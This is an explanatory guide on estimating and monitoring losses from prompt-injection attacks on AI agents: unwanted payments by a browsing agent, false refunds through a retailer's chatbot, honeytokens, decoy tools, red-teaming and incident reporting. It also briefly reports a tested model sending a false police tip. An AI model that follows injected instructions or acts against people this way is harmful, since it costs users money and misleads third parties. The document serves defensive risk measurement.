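For the browsing agent, the loss event is a payment the user didn't ask for. The evidence on attempts to cause one is so poor that a single range would suggest more knowledge than anyone has, so two estimates with different assumptions are clearer.

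The low estimate assumes that nobody targets this agent specifically. The agent encounters 50 ordinary web pages a year that contain instructions to make a payment (the lower of the two guesses from the web scans), and it follows the instructions on 0.5% of those pages. The high estimate reuses the earlier example of 500 such pages plus 10,000 visits to pages that criminals built to target this agent.

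The average loss depends on how much of the money comes back. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) multiplies the chance that someone detects a harmful action in time by the chance of then putting it right, and reduces the action's severity by the result. If users notice 70% of unwanted payments in time and banks reverse 70% of those, 49% of the money returns, and a $100 payment costs about $50 on average. The high estimate assumes no recovery and payments of $1,000, an amount a little above most of the averages that the British victim survey suggested for everyday fraud.

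| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50 | 10,500 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Successes a year | 0.25 | about 500 |
| Average loss | $50 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss a year | about $13 | about $500,000 |
| Expected loss per user | almost nothing | $1 |

The high estimate is about 40,000 times the low one. The high estimate assumes criminals are building pages for this agent and the low one assumes they aren't, so a midpoint would describe neither situation. On a logarithmic scale, the number of attempts accounts for half of the gap, so the maker should first find out how often its agents reach purpose-built pages.

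The estimate also needs a separate scenario for shared failures. If the hidden text in the earlier kettle review stayed up for a week on a page that the agents open 50,000 times a year, and fooled them half the time, it would cause about 480 unwanted payments, nearly as many as the high estimate for a full year.

If even two estimates seem too speculative, the maker can begin by ranking the risks. *MATRA* (2026) rates the risks of OpenClaw, an agent that consumers run themselves, from very low to very high. It covers both the easiest route for an attacker and all the feasible routes together. Ratings help the maker decide what to fix first, but the maker can't add them up or compare them with the price of a safeguard.

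### Stating the result

A single number such as "$86,000 a year" would badly mislead a finance director. It suggests a steady cost, although $50,000 of it comes from an event that will probably not happen in any given year. A short statement can keep the parts separate:

We expect everyday attacks on the assistant to cost an average of about $36,000 a year. This figure is very uncertain. The true average is probably between $100 and $120,000, and is as likely to be below $4,000 as above it. We also assume a 1% chance each year of a single failure that would cost about $5 million. That probability is a judgement and could be several times too high. We made this estimate in December 2026 and will revise it if the assistant gets a new model or new powers.

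The figures are rounded because "$35,708" would imply more precision than the inputs have. The statement also gives the mean and the median without using those terms, which many readers confuse.

The chance of losing more than a given amount is often even more useful. Murray and colleagues think that decision-makers may prefer such chances to an expected loss, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports its results this way. For Case A, with the shared failure included, the retailer could report a one in three chance of losing more than $10,000 next year, a 7% chance of losing more than $100,000 and a 1.4% chance of losing more than $1 million. A manager can compare each of these with a reserve, an insurance deductible or the cost of a safeguard. A phrase such as "significant risk" doesn't allow that comparison, and next year's losses could hardly prove it wrong.

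## Checking the estimate against the agent's own records

Nearly every number in Case A's estimate came from other systems. Once the assistant has run for a few months, the retailer can replace many of those numbers with counts from its own conversations, refunds and complaints. The first estimate is about 1,400 attempts a year, of which about 8 succeed, with a 90% range of 0.6 to 100 successes.

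### Reading a random sample

Staff can read a random sample of conversations and label each one as harmless, an attempted attack or a successful attack. Two people should label some of the same conversations independently, because frequent disagreement would mean the definitions are too vague.

Suppose a review of 10,000 conversations finds seven attempts. That is 0.07%, or 1,400 a year. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figure could be from about 560 to 2,900. The first estimate ranged from 200 to 10,000, so the sample narrows the range from 50-fold to fivefold. At two minutes per conversation, the review would take one person about two months.

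We learn much less about successes from the sample, because they are rare. If each conversation has a chance p of containing one, the chance that n random conversations contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of about 3/n on the success rate when no successes are found in n conversations. This is called the **rule of three**.

If staff find no successes in 10,000 conversations, the upper bound is about 3 in 10,000, or 600 a year for a service with 2 million conversations a year. The top of the first estimate's range was already 100, so this check adds almost nothing. To lower the bound to 100, staff would have to read 60,000 conversations without finding a success.

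The bound also assumes that readers recognise every successful attack. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 1,200 a year. They will miss most false claims about missing parcels, because these can be worded exactly like honest ones.

A language model can label far more conversations than people can, and people can then correct its errors by checking a sample. *SoK* (2026), a study that sorts prompt injections by technique, used prediction-powered inference to do this. One person relabelled 300 records, and the researchers adjusted the model's figure for each technique by the average difference between the two sets of labels. If a model labelled 0.3% of the retailer's conversations as attempts, but its rate on the checked sample was 0.2 percentage points higher than the staff's, the corrected rate would be 0.1%.

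The retailer would need to check far more than 300 conversations, because a random sample of that size in Case A would have only about a one in five chance of containing even one attempt. By contrast, the most common technique in *SoK* appeared in 98% of the checked records.

### Adding the flagged conversations

Attempts are easier to find among conversations the filter has flagged. Suppose the filter flags 1% of conversations, or 20,000 a year. Staff read 500 of these and find 20 attempts, which implies 800 a year. They also read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find two attempts, which implies about 400 more. The estimated total is about 1,200 attempts a year, of which the filter catches about two thirds.

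Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from those two unflagged attempts, because finding two is consistent with anywhere from about 50 to 1,400 missed attempts a year. A retailer that read only flagged conversations would report 800 attempts and have no estimate of how many it missed.

The missed attempts may also be the most dangerous. OpenAI has found that filters that classify inputs as hostile or ordinary usually miss fully developed attacks. One such attack, which outside researchers reported to the company in 2025, worked 50% of the time in testing. If 10 of the 400 missed attempts worked as often, they would produce five successes a year, more than half of the first estimate's total.

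Some flagged attempts come from people who don't plan to steal anything. OpenAI's monitors, for example, also flag researchers testing attacks on its platform. The retailer should keep a list of its own testers' accounts and count bug-bounty hunters separately from fraudsters.

### Planted records

A planted record, or honeytoken, is a fake customer, order or password that no honest user has a reason to touch. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the security researcher Spitzner with formalising the idea, and his four kinds of honeytoken include dummy database records. If the assistant opens a fake customer's order, somebody has probably manipulated the assistant, although the retailer must first check that its own staff or backup software didn't trigger the alert.

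Planted records are best at revealing mass theft. Suppose one order record in 1,000 is fake. A thief who copies 10,000 random records will almost certainly copy at least one fake, while a thief who copies 100 has about a 10% chance of doing so. Planted records won't reveal someone who looks up only a particular woman's address, because her record is real.

A planted password or access token triggers an alert only if the thief tries to use it. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the 104 real tokens in its stolen support cases, so a planted one might not have triggered an alert. Some planted files send an alert when a thief opens them, but *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that the alert fails if the thief is offline or feeds the file to an AI service that strips out active content.

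An operator can also plant fake tools and watch for calls to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that does this with tool names such as "admin_shell" and treats every call as a confirmed indirect injection. But a model can also call a fake tool by mistake or because a customer directly prompted it to, so staff should read the conversation behind each alert. The detector will also miss most refund fraud, since a fraudster needs only the real refund tool.

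Skilled attackers may recognise decoys. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an attacking AI agent correctly identified open-source decoy servers in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, and in 19% when the prompt didn't list any. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies of decoys against AI attackers include a comparison without decoys, so it's hard to tell how much protection decoys add.

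### Hired attackers

Hired attackers can measure how often attacks succeed against the retailer's own model, tools and safeguards, but they can't show how often real customers attack. They can also show which safeguard is stopping attacks by running the same attacks with a safeguard switched on and then off, as Gavish's team at Google does with simulated attacks.

Using automated attackers alongside human testers makes sense. OpenAI, quoted in Fortune (2025), said its trained attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

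The same testers can measure how well the retailer detects successful attacks. Suppose they obtain 50 false refunds through ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the staff who check the records. If the staff later identify 25, the detection rate is about 50%, with a plausible range of 36% to 64%. The rate for real fraud could be lower if fraudsters mostly tell simple lies while the testers use elaborate prompts.

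### Matching refunds and complaints

Some successful attacks show up only in records outside the chat. The retailer can match each refund to its conversation and then compare the customer's story with the courier's delivery record, the warehouse's list of returns and any dispute filed with the card company.

Suppose the assistant pays 40,000 refunds a year. If staff check 400 at random and find no false ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 300 false refunds a year. That is half the bound from reading 10,000 conversations, and it takes far fewer cases because every false refund is among the 40,000. Two false refunds in the 400 would suggest about 200 a year, many more than the first estimate, and ordinary lies would be the most likely reason.

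Complaints work better for finding redirected parcels. When a customer's laptop doesn't arrive, staff can look for a conversation that changed the delivery address. Complaints reveal very few data leaks, because the victims usually don't know about them.

Detection can also be slow. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July while Anthropic was testing it. Anthropic didn't detect this until late September, so a count of July incidents made in August would have missed it. The retailer should treat its records for the latest two or three months as incomplete.

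### What privacy rules limit

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a lawful reason for using personal data, to use only what it needs, and to delete the data when it no longer needs them. A company may also have promised its customers more than the law requires.

If the retailer deletes chats after 30 days, staff can't match a complaint made in the sixth week to its chat. If it removes names and addresses before staff read the chats, staff can't see that ten accounts share one address. And if customers can opt out of having their chats reviewed, fraudsters will probably do so more often than others, so the sample will understate fraud.

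The retailer can reduce the problem by keeping a short record without the text: a coded account number, the tools the assistant used, the amount paid and the filter's score. The maker of the browsing agent in Case B has a harder task, because its records could include users' email and bank pages. It may have to rely on counts that each user's device makes locally and on volunteers, who may visit different sites from other users.

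### Why a quiet log is weak evidence

If an average of λ attacks succeed in a period and the retailer detects a share d of them, the chance that it detects none is e^(−λd). For a true average of 8 successful attacks a year, or 4 in six months, the chance that it detects none in six months is e^(−4d).

| Share of successes detected | Chance of a silent six months |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 14% |
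| 10% | 67% |

Six months with no detections would be strong evidence that the true rate is below 8 a year if detection were perfect. If only 10% of incidents are detected, however, no detections is the most likely result even when the estimate is exactly right.

### Updating the estimate

Bayesian updating combines an earlier estimate, called the prior, with new observations. For a yearly number of successes, a convenient prior is a gamma distribution, which has a mean and a "shape". A low shape means a wide spread. A mean of 8 and a shape of 0.5 put 90% of the probability between about 0.03 and 31 successes a year. The new mean is:

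**(shape + successes detected) / (shape / prior mean + years observed × share detected)**

Suppose the retailer detects one success in six months. The prior adds 0.5 to the numerator and 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625 to the denominator.

| Share detected | Calculation | New mean per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 / (0.0625 + 0.5) | 2.7 |
| Half | 1.5 / (0.0625 + 0.25) | 4.8 |
| One in ten | 1.5 / (0.0625 + 0.05) | 13.3 |

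A single detected success lowers the estimate if detection is good and raises it if detection is poor. The retailer can't tell from the count alone how good detection is, so it needs a separate measurement, such as the one from hired attackers. Even if half of all successes are detected, the 90% range is wide, at about 0.6 to 12.5 a year.

The prior in this example is simpler than the first estimate, which had a median of 8 and a mean of about 27. Starting from a mean of 27 gives new means of 2.9 with full detection and 5.6 with half detection, so the choice of prior hardly matters after six months. If the average cost of a success stays as first assumed, the expected everyday loss falls from $36,000 a year to between about $4,000 and $7,500. The separate scenario of a $5 million failure doesn't change.

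The formula also ignores clustering, so a half-year with one success could come just before a half-year with 40.

### What operators have published

Developers and operators hold the data that would show how often people attack live agents, but they seem to have published very little of it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a library of attacks drawn partly from monitoring real use, but the success rates it reports come from tests. Tech Digest reported that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether new safeguards had measurably reduced successful injections.

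In *Prompt injection in 2026*, one small website-checking service reports that its model declined to answer in 0.38% of live calls. This is neither an attempt rate nor a success rate, because a model can refuse harmless text and obey hostile text.

An incident at the clothing company Gap is closer to Case A. EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* reports that users got Gap's chatbot to discuss sex toys. Sierra, which supplies the chatbot, said that a "bad actor" had attacked over a dozen of its clients' agents and that its detection system had stopped every attempt except the one at Gap, where somebody had misconfigured the safeguards. The article gives no attempt rate, but it shows that a configuration error can undo a safeguard that works elsewhere.

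### Incident-reporting schemes

Shared incident reports could eventually fill some of these gaps. The most relevant scheme for a retailer is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented as a draft in August. Companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses, much as airline staff report theirs to a NASA system. According to Axios's *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft calls for both companies that develop models and companies that deploy them to take part.

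The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), explains that American companies can voluntarily report AI security incidents through a web form. The government also plans a centre for sharing threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports about AI, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), but Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre had no timeline.

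Mandatory reporting schemes will supply little data for Case A. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, explain that California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident and that, from the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. All three define such incidents far too narrowly to include a false refund. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends adding near misses and specifying which data developers must preserve. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want reporting to cover agents and openly available models too.

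Counts from different schemes won't match, because the schemes define incidents differently. NIST, the US standards agency, lists prompt injection as an example of an AI cybersecurity incident. Federal guidance from October 2026 also defines a "control incident", in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without instructions to do so. Hoefer points out that this definition excludes actions caused mainly by prompt injection, so a count of control incidents would leave out the attacks that matter most in Case B.

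Databases built from news stories have a similar problem. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) collects articles about weaknesses in one AI browser. The OECD's monitor classifies one article as describing a "hazard", which could lead to harm, and another as describing an "incident".

A scheme could supply a rate only if it also collected traffic figures, including those of companies with no attacks. If 50 shops together reported 30 successful attacks in 100 million conversations, the rate would be 0.3 per million conversations, or 0.6 successful attacks a year in Case A.

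### When to make a fresh estimate

Updating works only while the agent and its monitoring stay roughly the same. Four changes call for a fresh estimate:

- The agent gets new tools or permissions. Claude in Chrome, for example, can now act without asking the user to approve every step. If the agent in Case B did the same, its maker could no longer count on users to stop unwanted payments.
- The model changes. In Anthropic's current browser test, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, before additional safeguards.
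- Somebody publishes an attack on the agent or its software. In July 2026 Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) described a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a service that companies use to build support chatbots. A retailer using it would have had to check whether anyone had exploited the flaw before Google fixed it.
- The detector changes. Anthropic replaced the model that judged whether its test attacks had succeeded, and the new process produces fewer false positives. A fall in the measured rate could therefore come partly from the new judge.

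The old estimate can still be the starting point, with a wider spread. After a change of model, the retailer might keep its mean of 4.8 successes a year but set the shape back to 0.5, so new records quickly outweigh the old ones.

### Questions for someone else's estimate

1. Which losses does it count, and who bears them? An estimate that adds the shop's losses to its customers' may count the same stolen coat twice.
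2. Do the attempt rate and the success rate use the same unit? Applying a success rate per message to whole conversations can make the total far too low.
3. Did anyone read conversations that the filter had not flagged? If not, the estimate leaves out every attack that the filter missed.
4. What share of known test attacks did the monitoring catch? Without this number, poor detection can look like safety.
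5. Did the success rate come from this model, with these tools and a realistic number of tries? A rate from a fixed list of old attacks will usually be too low.
6. Does it show the chance and cost of one failure that hits every customer? An average can hide a loss that the company couldn't survive.
7. What has changed since its date? An estimate made before the agent could pay refunds says nothing about refund fraud.
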